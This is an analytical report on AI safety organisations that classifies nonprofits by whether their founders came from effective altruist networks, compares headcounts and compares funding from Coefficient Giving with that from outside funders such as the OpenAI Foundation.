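Stephen McAleese posted the list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in September 2025. To measure how fast the field was growing, he recorded when each organisation started and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time workers as one. His total was about 1,100 FTEs, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and campaigning.

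He found the organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He used their websites to estimate how many people worked at each organisation. Where only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed the proportion. He thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, for sharing data.

McAleese has since revised the list, and its totals no longer match its tables. He had entered Apart Research twice, and he deleted one of the rows after a reader noticed. The technical table now has 69 rows that add up to 629 FTEs, but the total printed at the bottom is still 70 organisations and 645 FTEs. For non-technical work, he gives totals of 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the text but lists only 45 organisations, with 489 FTEs, in the table. The tally below uses the 114 rows in the two tables, because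 nobody can look up the founders of an unnamed organisation.

MATS may have a better list. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* is an informal account by a contractor who spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to find every organisation in the field for MATS, along with each one's headcount and annual spending. MATS owns the data, and the contractor expected it to publish a formal report later that year.

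The other recent sources are less suitable for counting. *Map of AI Safety v2* announces an online map whose 16 categories include blogs, newsletters and podcasts. The directory *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations, including companies, in 16 countries. Its compiler added one French company only because a user asked, without good evidence that the company works on safety.

### From 114 rows to 60 nonprofits

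Most of the work on the list takes place outside independent nonprofits. Removing everything else cuts the staff total by more than half.

| Step | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in both tables | 114 | 1,118 |
| Merge six organisations that appear in both | −6 | 0 |
| Remove companies | −15 | −183 |
| Remove government and state-sponsored bodies | −6 | −151 |
| Remove university groups and centres | −23 | −204 |
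| Remove a funder, a foundation's institute and a lone researcher | −3 | −31 |
| Remove MIRI's closed technical programme | 0 | −10 |
| Left, including AI Now | 61 | 539 |
| Left, without AI Now | 60 | 524 |

The six double entries are Epoch AI (which studies trends in AI), the Center for AI Safety, MIRI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. McAleese seems to have divided their staff between technical and other work, so the tally adds the two figures, such as 5 plus 20 for Epoch. For MIRI, the tally includes only the 5 people he lists under advocacy, because its technical row has a closing date of 2024.

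Fourteen of the 23 university entries are professors' research groups, such as Max Tegmark's at MIT and Dawn Song's at Berkeley. The others are centres and teams, such as Stuart Russell's CHAI, the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge and a Harvard student group. Two of the 23, including Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had already closed.

Excluding universities probably lowers the outside share, since professors are the people most likely to work on safety without having come through either network. But a professor who hires doctoral students to study AI safety has not founded a nonprofit, so it would be odd to count the group as one.

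The funder is Open Philanthropy, and the foundation's institute is the Ada Lovelace Institute. AI Now is therefore the only institute on the list that mainly studies present harms, and the narrow total excludes it.

### The tally

Under the sorting rule, the organisations divide as follows.

| Origin | Organisations, narrow | FTEs, narrow | Organisations, with AI Now | FTEs, with AI Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
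| Outside-founded | 5 (8%) | 67 (13%) | 6 (10%) | 82 (15%) |
| Mixed origin | 5 (8%) | 36 (7%) | 5 (8%) | 36 (7%) |
| EA-lineage core | 26 (43%) | 266 (51%) | 26 (43%) | 266 (49%) |
| Unknown | 24 (40%) | 155 (30%) | 24 (39%) | 155 (29%) |
| Total | 60 | 524 | 61 | 539 |

These are the narrow groups in full, with McAleese's FTEs for the larger organisations:

- **Outside-founded:** PauseAI (20), The Future Society (18), the Center for Long-term AI (12), LawZero (10) and Encode (7).
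- **Mixed origin:** the Future of Life Institute (10), ControlAI (10), Concordia AI (8), EleutherAI (5) and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (3).
- **Core:** the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), METR (31), Epoch AI (25), MATS (20), Apollo Research (19), Constellation (18), FAR.AI (15), SaferAI (14), Redwood Research (10), the Simon Institute (10), Forethought, Palisade Research, MIRI, CeSIA, Rethink Priorities, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the AI Futures Project, PIBBSS, Dovetail, the Alignment Research Center, AI Impacts, Truthful AI, CORAL, Orthogonal, AI Lab Watch and the AI Policy Institute.
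- **Unknown:** Apart Research (30), the AI Objectives Institute (16), Transluce (15), the Center for AI Safety (10), CARMA (10), the London Initiative for Safe AI (10), Timaeus, the Safe AI Forum, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Cosmos Institute, the Transformative Futures Institute, Geodesic, Cadenza Labs, the Meaning Alignment Institute, Aether, Contramont, CaML, Simplex, Decode Research, Formation Research, AI Standards Lab, Luthien and the International AI Governance Alliance.

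The verdicts on the outside-founded and mixed groups, and several of the core verdicts, such as those on Redwood, SaferAI and CeSIA, come from the founders' histories in the earlier sections. The other core verdicts come from widely known facts about a founder. For instance, William MacAskill helped start Forethought, and Owain Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before founding Truthful AI.

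Some organisations in the core might be reclassified as mixed origin after closer research, because a founder with a past in the movement can have a co-founder without one. Probably few would be reclassified as outside-founded, because every founder would need to have come from outside the movement.

The unknown group is large partly because funding alone doesn't determine how an organisation is classified. The Center for AI Safety, for example, would move to the core if its Open Philanthropy funding counted. Some organisations in the unknown group may also turn out to be companies, which would remove them from the list.

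The legal forms of the Center for Long-term AI and Concordia AI are also uncertain. Excluding these two organisations would leave 4 outside-founded ones out of 58, or 7%.

### Headcounts that look wrong

Staff numbers should be a better measure of the outside effort's size than a count of organisations, since a one-person project and a laboratory each count as one. But many of the staff numbers are guesses, and the outside-founded group is small enough that one bad guess could distort the total.

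PauseAI has the largest headcount in that group, at 20. But its global organisation says it needs $300,000 a year to survive, which would pay 20 full-time people $15,000 each. McAleese may have counted volunteers or included the three employees of PauseAI US, which belongs with the core. If the real figure for the global organisation were 5, the outside share of FTEs would fall from 13% to 10%.

McAleese counts 5 FTEs at EleutherAI, while EleutherAI's website lists 15 full- and part-time staff. Both figures could be accurate if most of the 15 work part-time or on something other than safety. Counting all 15 as FTEs would raise the mixed group from 36 FTEs to 46 and leave the outside-founded group unchanged.

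Readers who knew particular organisations thought some of McAleese's figures were too low and others too high. A researcher at CHAI put its technical safety staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's 10. Another researcher, at the Leverhulme Centre, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 full-time-equivalent staff listed there worked on the governance of very powerful AI, and that the rest did a broad range of ethics and humanities research. He expected similar overcounting at the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated some of the non-technical figures.

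The tally excludes universities, and these corrections show how unreliable it would be to add them. CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre both have mixed origins. They would add 35 FTEs to that group on McAleese's figures, almost doubling it, and about 24 on the readers' figures.

State-sponsored bodies are even harder to measure. McAleese lists 10 FTEs for China's CnAISDA, while *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes it as having no staff and almost no budget. Its experts have jobs elsewhere, so it is reasonable either to count them or to leave them out.

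The contractor behind those notes had the same difficulty with nonprofits. Nick Fitz appeared in a senior position at four organisations, because he had funded safety groups for years and often took an advisory or leadership role in them, so adding up team pages would count him four times. Another organisation, Non-Trivial, supports young people's research on subjects from biosecurity to global health. The contractor estimated that 10–25% of its effort and money went to AI risk, so it would be inaccurate either to count all of its staff or to leave it out.

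Even perfect headcounts would soon be out of date. LawZero launched with 15 staff and wants more than 200. If it reached that size while every other organisation on the list stayed the same, the outside share of FTEs would rise from 13% to 36%. The other organisations will change size too, but a rise like that would reflect Yoshua Bengio's success in raising money from two governments. It wouldn't mean that founding an organisation outside the networks had become more common.

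### Organisations missing from the list

McAleese published his list where effective altruists and rationalists would read it, and got some of his data from MATS, which belongs to the core of those networks. It was probably easier for him to find organisations those communities already knew.

The order of his technical table gives a small hint of this. The entries run by founding date from 2000 to 2025, but the last nine are out of order, perhaps because he added them later. Six of the nine are university researchers or centres, including Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018.

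In the comments, the CHAI researcher said that the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that openly call their work AI safety. He also mentioned American university programmes on "responsible AI", and argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, leaving out those who do the same work elsewhere. McAleese agreed. Another reader was surprised not to see three policy groups, Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese replied that he had never come across them.

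Most of the Chinese groups missing from McAleese's list would not affect the tally, because they belong to universities or the state. A policy group missing from the list was not necessarily founded outside these networks. The list also lacks organisations with ties to effective altruism, such as WhiteBox Research in Manila and AI Safety Hong Kong. If McAleese missed core and outside organisations at the same rate, his omissions would not change the percentages.

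The nonprofits in the earlier sections allow a rough check on whether he did. Those sections included six organisations that work on catastrophic risk, had started by September 2025 and appear to have been founded outside these networks. His list has all of them except AI Safety Asia. It also has all but one of the six with mixed origins, missing only Japan's AI Alignment Network. Finding 10 out of 12 is quite good, although both omissions are in Asia.

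The check is less reassuring than it looks, because an organisation that is easy to find with one search is usually easy to find with another. A group that publishes only in Korean or Portuguese could be missing from both searches. If it also never calls its work AI safety, even a native speaker could overlook it.

The whole list may be too short. One reader found that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than those he made in 2022, and asked whether the true number of technical researchers might be 50–100% above the latest figure. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, but had also changed his method. He now assumes that an organisation always had as many staff as it has today, which inflates the estimates for early years.

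The field has also grown since he made the list. McAleese estimated that the number of technical organisations was rising by 24% a year and non-technical ones by about 30%. If those rates continued, a list made in October 2026 would have roughly a quarter more names. Many founders of these newer organisations would have come to the subject after ChatGPT, when people could hear about the dangers of AI without reading LessWrong, so the older list may also understate the share of organisations founded outside these networks because of its age.

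Adding every unfamiliar name would not improve the count much, though. The contractor's notes describe many websites that somebody made in a burst of enthusiasm, with a statement of the problem's importance, contact details and nothing else. The contractor gave the Legal Safety Lab in the Netherlands as an example, but had heard that it might be working quietly. It probably is, given its grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An empty website is therefore poor evidence that an organisation does nothing, and anyone making a fuller count would have to check each organisation some other way.

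### How one line in a biography moves a case

The count of outside-founded organisations may also be too high, because some founders have ties that are easy to miss. One example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies on AI policy. It isn't on McAleese's list, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes it as bipartisan, with 34 employees and a former congressman as its founder. Based on this information alone, it would count as outside-founded and would be the largest organisation in that category.

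Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported for Semafor that Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company for treating addiction, co-founded the organisation with the congressman and was paying for the whole project himself. Gastfriend had co-founded a student group for effective altruists at Harvard. Running a local group counts as a role in the movement, so the organisation has mixed origins.

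This fact about a student society noticeably affects the outside-founded group's share of full-time-equivalent staff. Adding Americans for Responsible Innovation to the tally as outside-founded would raise that share from 13% to 18%, while adding it as mixed would lower it to 12%.

Matsakis found a similar tie at the AI Policy Institute, which is on the list with one FTE. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had started a cryptocurrency company and another that found people personal assistants. He said his first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance. By 2023 he was trying to distance himself from effective altruism, but a 2016 speaker biography showed that he had helped direct a project to set up effective altruist groups at every college. The institute is in the core group because of that biography.

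A reporter looked into these two founders because their groups were lobbying Congress. Few people have had a reason to investigate the founders of a small think tank in, say, Brussels or Manila. Some of the five organisations counted as outside-founded could also have a co-founder with ties to these networks, as Gastfriend did. The most likely is The Future Society, because Nicolas Miailhe's co-founders at Harvard are less well documented than he is.

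A looser rule that treated funding as a tie to these networks would leave only the Center for Long-term AI in the category, and only because its funders seem to be unknown. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation in a student newspaper, ties Encode to effective altruism because it gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Future Society, PauseAI and LawZero have received money from the same circle of donors.

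The Stanford Review considers people's backgrounds in a way closer to this report's sorting rule. It connects Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that supported an open letter by AI company employees in July 2026, to the movement through its leaders' careers. One leader, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. That job counts as a tie if it came before Guidelight was founded. His 2016 talk at an effective altruism conference, which the newspaper also cites, would not be enough on its own.

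### The range the data support

The lowest defensible figure for the narrow total is about 5 of 60 organisations, or 8%. If all 24 organisations of unknown origin were founded outside these networks, the figure would be 29, or 48%. That is very unlikely, because many of them are small groups doing the kind of technical research that the core developed, and some of their founders probably met their first colleagues or funders through it.

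If the unknown organisations split the same way as the 36 classified ones, three or four of them would be outside-founded, bringing the share to about 14%. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because ties to the networks are often visible on public forums, so organisations without ties are more likely to end up as unknown. If a third of the unknown group were outside-founded, the total would be 13, or 22%.

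A reasonable range is therefore 5 to 13 of the 60 nonprofits, or 8% to 22%. Under the same assumptions, these nonprofits have 13% to 23% of the staff by McAleese's headcounts, although the lower figure drops to 10% if PauseAI has 5 full-time people rather than 20. Including the five organisations of mixed origin would raise the range to 10 to 18. These ranges don't account for nonprofits missing from the list, which would raise the count, or for hidden ties, which would lower it. Neither effect can be measured with the available data.

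The broad total has no comparable range, because nobody has listed institutes that mainly study present harms as thoroughly as McAleese listed work on advanced AI. His list includes only two of these institutes, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Adding the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Human Line Project to AI Now would make 8 outside-founded organisations out of 63, or 13%. Ten more outside-founded institutes that study present harms would raise the share to 25%.

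## How does their funding compare with that of the effective altruist core?

Coefficient Giving, the core's main funder, gives more to AI safety than all the other large philanthropic funders combined. It committed $168 million to technical research, security and field-building (training people and helping them into jobs) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

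Coefficient Giving had not been sure that it would grow this fast. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might concentrate on helping to create new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first. By September it was emphasising speed, because it thought that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a few years and expected a wave of new donors whose money the field would need time to prepare for.

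Three grants alone total almost $300 million. Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research, received $160 million. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute is small by comparison.

These figures are total commitments, so they overstate what the recipients can spend in a year. Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year and Epoch's is about $23 million. Coefficient's announcement gives no period for Resolution's grant. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany may give LawZero also overstates what it could spend in a year.

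*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, argues that the core's close relationship with major donors helps explain its rise. Campos has firsthand knowledge of this as the founder of SaferAI.

### Coefficient's share of the money

The most useful public comparison is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants. The edition of 1 November 2026 covers 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

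Manifund doesn't sort the funders by origin. In the table below, "close" means a funder's founders or main donors came from effective altruism or rationalism, and "outside" means they have no known role in either. "Unclear" covers funders that pool money from mostly unnamed donors, or whose founders are poorly documented.

| Funder | Tie to the networks | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
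|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Close | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Close | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Close | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | Close | 30 | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | Close | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | Close | 7 | 23 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Unclear | 15 | 40 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unclear | No figure | 100 |
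| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unclear | No figure | 10 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Outside | 0 | 250 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Outside | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and several of its founders had worked in effective altruism. Lightcone Commons is a joint grant-making scheme started by the people who run LessWrong. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, pays for the GTR fund.

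Coefficient provided 72% of the 2025 total, and Schmidt Sciences 2%. Coefficient's giving should more than double in 2026 but fall to 54% of the total, because several other funders are increasing theirs faster. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences together make up 15% of the 2026 estimate.

Counting all the funders whose status is unclear as outside funders would raise the outside share to 4% in 2025 and 23% in 2026. The 2025 figure may be too low, because Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months and Manifund does not estimate how much of that it gave in 2025. If it gave all of it that year, the share would be 9%.

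### How firm these shares are

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient ($409 million) differs from Coefficient's own ($351 million) because the two cover different things. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds: $324.3 million from one for AI and $85 million from another for reducing global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the $85 million probably went to work that has little to do with AI.

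The public lists also leave out some grants. Coefficient's $351 million covers only three kinds of AI work, yet it is more than the AI fund's whole list for that year. So $409 million is probably too high in one respect and too low in another. Using $351 million instead would hardly change the comparison, since Coefficient would still account for 69% of the total.

The figures for 2026 are harder to check. The same two lists showed only about $287 million for the year so far and included neither the Resolution grant nor the Redwood grant, so outsiders can't yet verify most of the $1 billion.

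Some money appears in more than one row. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. But the rows that visibly overlap are small. Removing all of BlueDot's expected grants for 2026, the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund and the old Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons would lower the total by about $16 million, or less than 1%.

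A bigger problem is that the rows list who distributes the money, not who donated it. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's funds, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons. A nonprofit with grants from all three might therefore appear to have varied donors while relying heavily on Moskovitz.

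Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's share of the field can only be estimated. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including a little over $200 million from donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures. If its AI funding was split the same way, Good Ventures provided roughly $330 million of it, or 58% of Manifund's total for the field. The share was higher if the other donors gave proportionally less to AI, as they may have.

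Several entries are also guesses, and they can change a lot. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the July edition on LessWrong, estimated Longview's giving for the year at roughly $350 million by doubling the increase shown on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June, about $177 million. By November, Manifund was using $200 million, a target from a recruitment page that Longview had since taken down. The $150 million difference is 15 times what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025.

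Manifund is a funder close to the networks, so it may know less about donors elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) suggests that the field is larger than the bulletin implies. It puts philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about 20 times the spending on AI safety and security in 2024. By that estimate, AI safety and security received $450–750 million in 2024. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical research, security and field-building that year.

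On those numbers, Coefficient's three areas made up only 22% to 37% of the money. Including its spending on AI policy would raise the share, and the estimate is rough and probably uses a broader definition than Manifund's. Still, it is safer to read 72% as Coefficient's share of the best-known funders' giving than as its share of all funding.

Coefficient Giving agrees that it and Good Ventures provide too much of the field's funding. It writes that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, and that advocates need donors who suit their political setting, such as European donors for a group working on European policy. It also admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, a mistake that a less concentrated field might have avoided. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already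 been funding some of this research.

Most grantees probably couldn't have kept Coefficient's share of their income below half in 2025. The other funders in the table gave $157 million in total. If every grantee had matched each dollar from Coefficient with one from those funders, Coefficient could have given only $157 million, far less than it did.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences

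Almost all the growth in outside money depends on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026, the foundation announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund's estimate of $250 million assumes that much more will follow. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by November.

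If it gives only $130 million to AI resilience in 2026, the two outside funders' share of the total falls from 15% to 9%, or to about 1% if the grants are delayed until 2027. Donors don't always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund thinks this funding never materialised.

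The foundation's larger promises are even less informative about safety funding. According to Newsday, it has committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience without saying how quickly it will pay. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) promises at least $1 billion within a year, but across all the foundation's programmes. The People-First AI Fund, which is separate from AI safety, gave its first $40.5 million to 208 American community groups.

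This money is independent of effective altruism but closely tied to the AI industry. A nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models, or lobbies for laws that would reduce its profits, might hesitate to depend on a foundation whose wealth rises and falls with the company's value. To avoid a similar conflict, Coefficient normally donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants don't affect the value of anything it owns.

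Schmidt Sciences, a more conventional outside funder, mainly supports academic research. In 2025 it gave a little over $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. Such grants help professors and their students but rarely lead to new nonprofits. Much of Schmidt Sciences' other AI spending goes to beneficial uses of AI or to making AI more capable.

It also has few staff to manage more spending. Manifund estimates that only two of its staff work on AI safety, and Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Its advisory board includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient until 2025 and sat on Redwood's board until 2024, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund. An outside funder can have good reasons to consult them, since they know the field, but it may end up funding the research that the core considers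 promising.

Few other large donors have arrived. According to the July bulletin, the big funders apart from the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for years, and AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Beckers is partly a new donor. He launched the GTR fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, but his foundation had supported a few safety groups since 2023.

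### Foundations and governments missing from the bulletin

The largest omission is philanthropy concerned with AI's effects on society. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, started Humanity AI and committed $500 million to it over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes their aim as reducing the influence that AI's wealthy developers have over the technology. Some of these donors had already helped start organisations outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

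The commitment averages $100 million a year, ten times what Schmidt Sciences spent on AI safety in 2025, but only some of it will fund safety work, even in the broad sense. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the arts, labour, democracy, education and security as the subjects Humanity AI's members support. A grant to help musicians negotiate with AI companies, for example, might be worthwhile without preventing any serious harm.

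The money has also moved slowly. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the coalition announced its first $18.1 million in May 2026. Twelve organisations received $500,000 each, the research institute Data & Society received $3 million to lead a programme on AI and civic life, and the coalition kept $10 million for a later open call. These add up to $19 million, so Griffin presumably rounded or miscounted one of them. Either way, only about $9 million had gone to named organisations seven months after the launch.

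The big foundations do fund a little work on catastrophic risk. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, totaling $450,000, for meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI's dangers. Packard belongs to the Humanity AI coalition but made both grants in its own name, the first in the year the coalition began.

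Governments mostly fund their own institutes, but some of their money goes to outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million) for research worldwide and has chosen its first 60 recipients. The project's partners include public bodies in Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so Manifund's table may already include part of the £27 million.

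Companies give computing power as well as money. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, though NVIDIA can provide computing power more cheaply than anyone else.

If all this is added to the 2026 table, a generous estimate is that outside funders would provide roughly $500 million of $2.08 billion, or 24%, including NVIDIA's computing. This assumes that Humanity AI spends its full $100 million a year on safety, that the Alignment Project spends its £27 million in one year and gets none of it from funders already listed, and that LawZero receives its maximum over five years, or about $40 million a year. Counting the unclear funders as outside too would raise the share to 31%, with more than two-thirds of the money still coming from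 funders close to the networks.

### What the organisations themselves receive

Funders' totals don't show how much money outside-founded organisations receive, since a funder from the effective altruist core can support a group that began elsewhere. A fair comparison would use several years of accounts for every organisation, because a single year can mislead. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists the income in Redwood's tax filings as $13.9 million in 2021, $12.0 million in 2022, $10.0 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024.

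Redwood continued to operate in 2024, spending $2.9 million with the help of reserves from earlier grants. Ranking by that year's funding alone would put Redwood, one of the core's best-known laboratories, far below PauseAI. Its average over the four years, $9.0 million, is more informative, though some of that money probably paid for Constellation, a shared workspace whose head of operations was on Redwood's payroll in 2022.

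The other organisations keep accounts in different countries, and several are too young to have filed for many years, so the table below combines Redwood's filings with budgets and grants. Most of the figures predate Coefficient's large grants of 2026. The table includes DAIR, which belongs only in the broad count, and AI Safety Asia in place of Encode and the Center for Long-term AI, which have no usable figures.

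| Organisation | Origin | $ million a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Outside | 20 | Launch funding, spread over 18 months |
| DAIR | Outside | At most 3.7 | Launch funding, 2021 |
| The Future Society | Outside | At least 0.34 | Grants from one funder, 2025 |
| PauseAI | Outside | 0.2 | Average spending, May 2023 to June 2026 |
| AI Safety Asia | Outside | 0.1 | One grant, January 2026 |
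| FAR.AI | Core | Over 30 | Funding commitments made in 2025 |
| Redwood Research | Core | 9.0 | Average income, 2021 to 2024 |
| Epoch AI | Core | Under 8.5 | Coefficient's support over four years, averaged |
| CeSIA | Core | 0.34 | Planned first-year budget, 2024 |
| SaferAI | Core | At least 0.2 | Grants from one funder, 2025 |
| **Median, outside five** | | 0.34 | |
| **Median, core five** | | About 8.5 | |
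| **Largest, outside five** | | 20 | LawZero |
| **Largest, core five** | | Over 30 | FAR.AI |

The core's median funding is about 25 times that of the outside groups. That exaggerates the gap, because the outside median of $336,000 is only what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave The Future Society. McAleese counted the equivalent of 18 full-time staff there, and $336,000 would pay each of them less than $19,000. If The Future Society's actual income were above $3.7 million, DAIR would become the middle organisation and the core's median would be little more than twice the outside median. The true ratio is probably between those two figures.

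Missing money affects the core's median less. SaferAI certainly receives more than the $200,000 from one funder, but it would need over $8 million a year to change the result. The choice of organisations matters more. Large grants tend to be announced, and many of the core's 26 nonprofits are groups of a few people that have never had one. Five nonprofits chosen at random from the core would probably have a lower median.

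LawZero has 82% of the outside group's money. The three organisations other than LawZero and DAIR have a little over $600,000 a year between them. Funding in the core is also concentrated, since FAR.AI has more than 60% of the total, but the three core organisations other than FAR.AI and Redwood still have about $9 million, roughly 14 times as much as the three in the outside group.

The 2026 grants raise both medians. The core's median becomes $23 million a year, with Redwood at $35 million and Epoch at $23 million. If PauseAI received the full grant most recently recommended for it by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in one year, it would have about $1.5 million, which would become the outside median. LawZero could become the richest of all ten organisations if the two governments paid in full over five years, but this would not change the outside median.

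EleutherAI, with the $2.8 million in revenue that Holdings gives, would fall between the two medians.

### Money that crosses between the groups

The effective altruist core also receives money from outside funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a team on technical questions in AI policy, and train at least 20 fellows a year. It argues that having several funders protects its independence.

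The funding sources behind FAR.AI's five supporters overlap. Coefficient has also supported the Georgetown centre. The AI Safety Fund got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic partners that included Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences could therefore each have helped FAR.AI through two of the five supporters. FAR.AI doesn't publish how much each supporter gave, so Coefficient might have provided a third of the $30 million or nearly all of it.

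Money more often goes from effective altruist networks to groups founded outside them, as it has to PauseAI, The Future Society and LawZero. The Future of Life Institute, which is of mixed origin, gave away $7.08 million in 2025. Its second-largest grant, $1.95 million, went to Stuart Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. That makes the institute an important early funder of the association, and perhaps the main one.

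Better grant records could eventually replace these partial figures. In August 2026, Manifund launched Trace, a database of AI safety funding. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in grants from over 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Anyone who added founders' backgrounds to the database could calculate how much outside-founded groups received each year.

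The answer would still involve a lot of guesswork. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and that some totals are Manifund's own best guesses. For example, Trace credits the Tactical Opportunities Fund with $47 million since the fund began, but lists the recipients of only 9% of that money.

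## What makes it harder to found a safety nonprofit without these networks?

An outside founder's biggest disadvantage is that the people with money and experience in AI safety don't know them. Coefficient Giving doesn't require applicants to have ties to effective altruism, but knowing these people saves time at nearly every step between having an idea and running an organisation. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years want to move quickly.

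Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the fullest account of how lacking these networks makes it harder to found a safety nonprofit. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This conflict of interest is less worrying because the article criticises the circle around that funder.

### Meeting people and vetting them

Most founders need collaborators before they need money. According to Transformer, the field clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and almost every safety researcher has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Online, the Alignment Forum admits only authors who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough, and one recommended way to earn that trust is to post a lot of good work on LessWrong.

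Programmes for newcomers can also bring them to the places where these networks gather. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a scheme for researchers from outside the company that requires letters of reference but no academic credentials. Fellows can work from Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley used by the core of these networks. They can also work remotely, but are then less likely to meet a future co-founder. EleutherAI's founders met on public chat servers, without such a programme or workspace.

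Alex Altair, who runs the small research group Dovetail, told Transformer that when people applied to join his team, he could simply message the ones he already knew. A stranger was "literally a random person from the internet", whom he had to vet. He wasn't claiming that strangers make worse researchers, but vetting them takes work, and he had in effect already vetted his acquaintances over years of talking to them. A small team with little time will therefore tend to choose people it knows, even if it would like to hire outsiders.

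### The first grant

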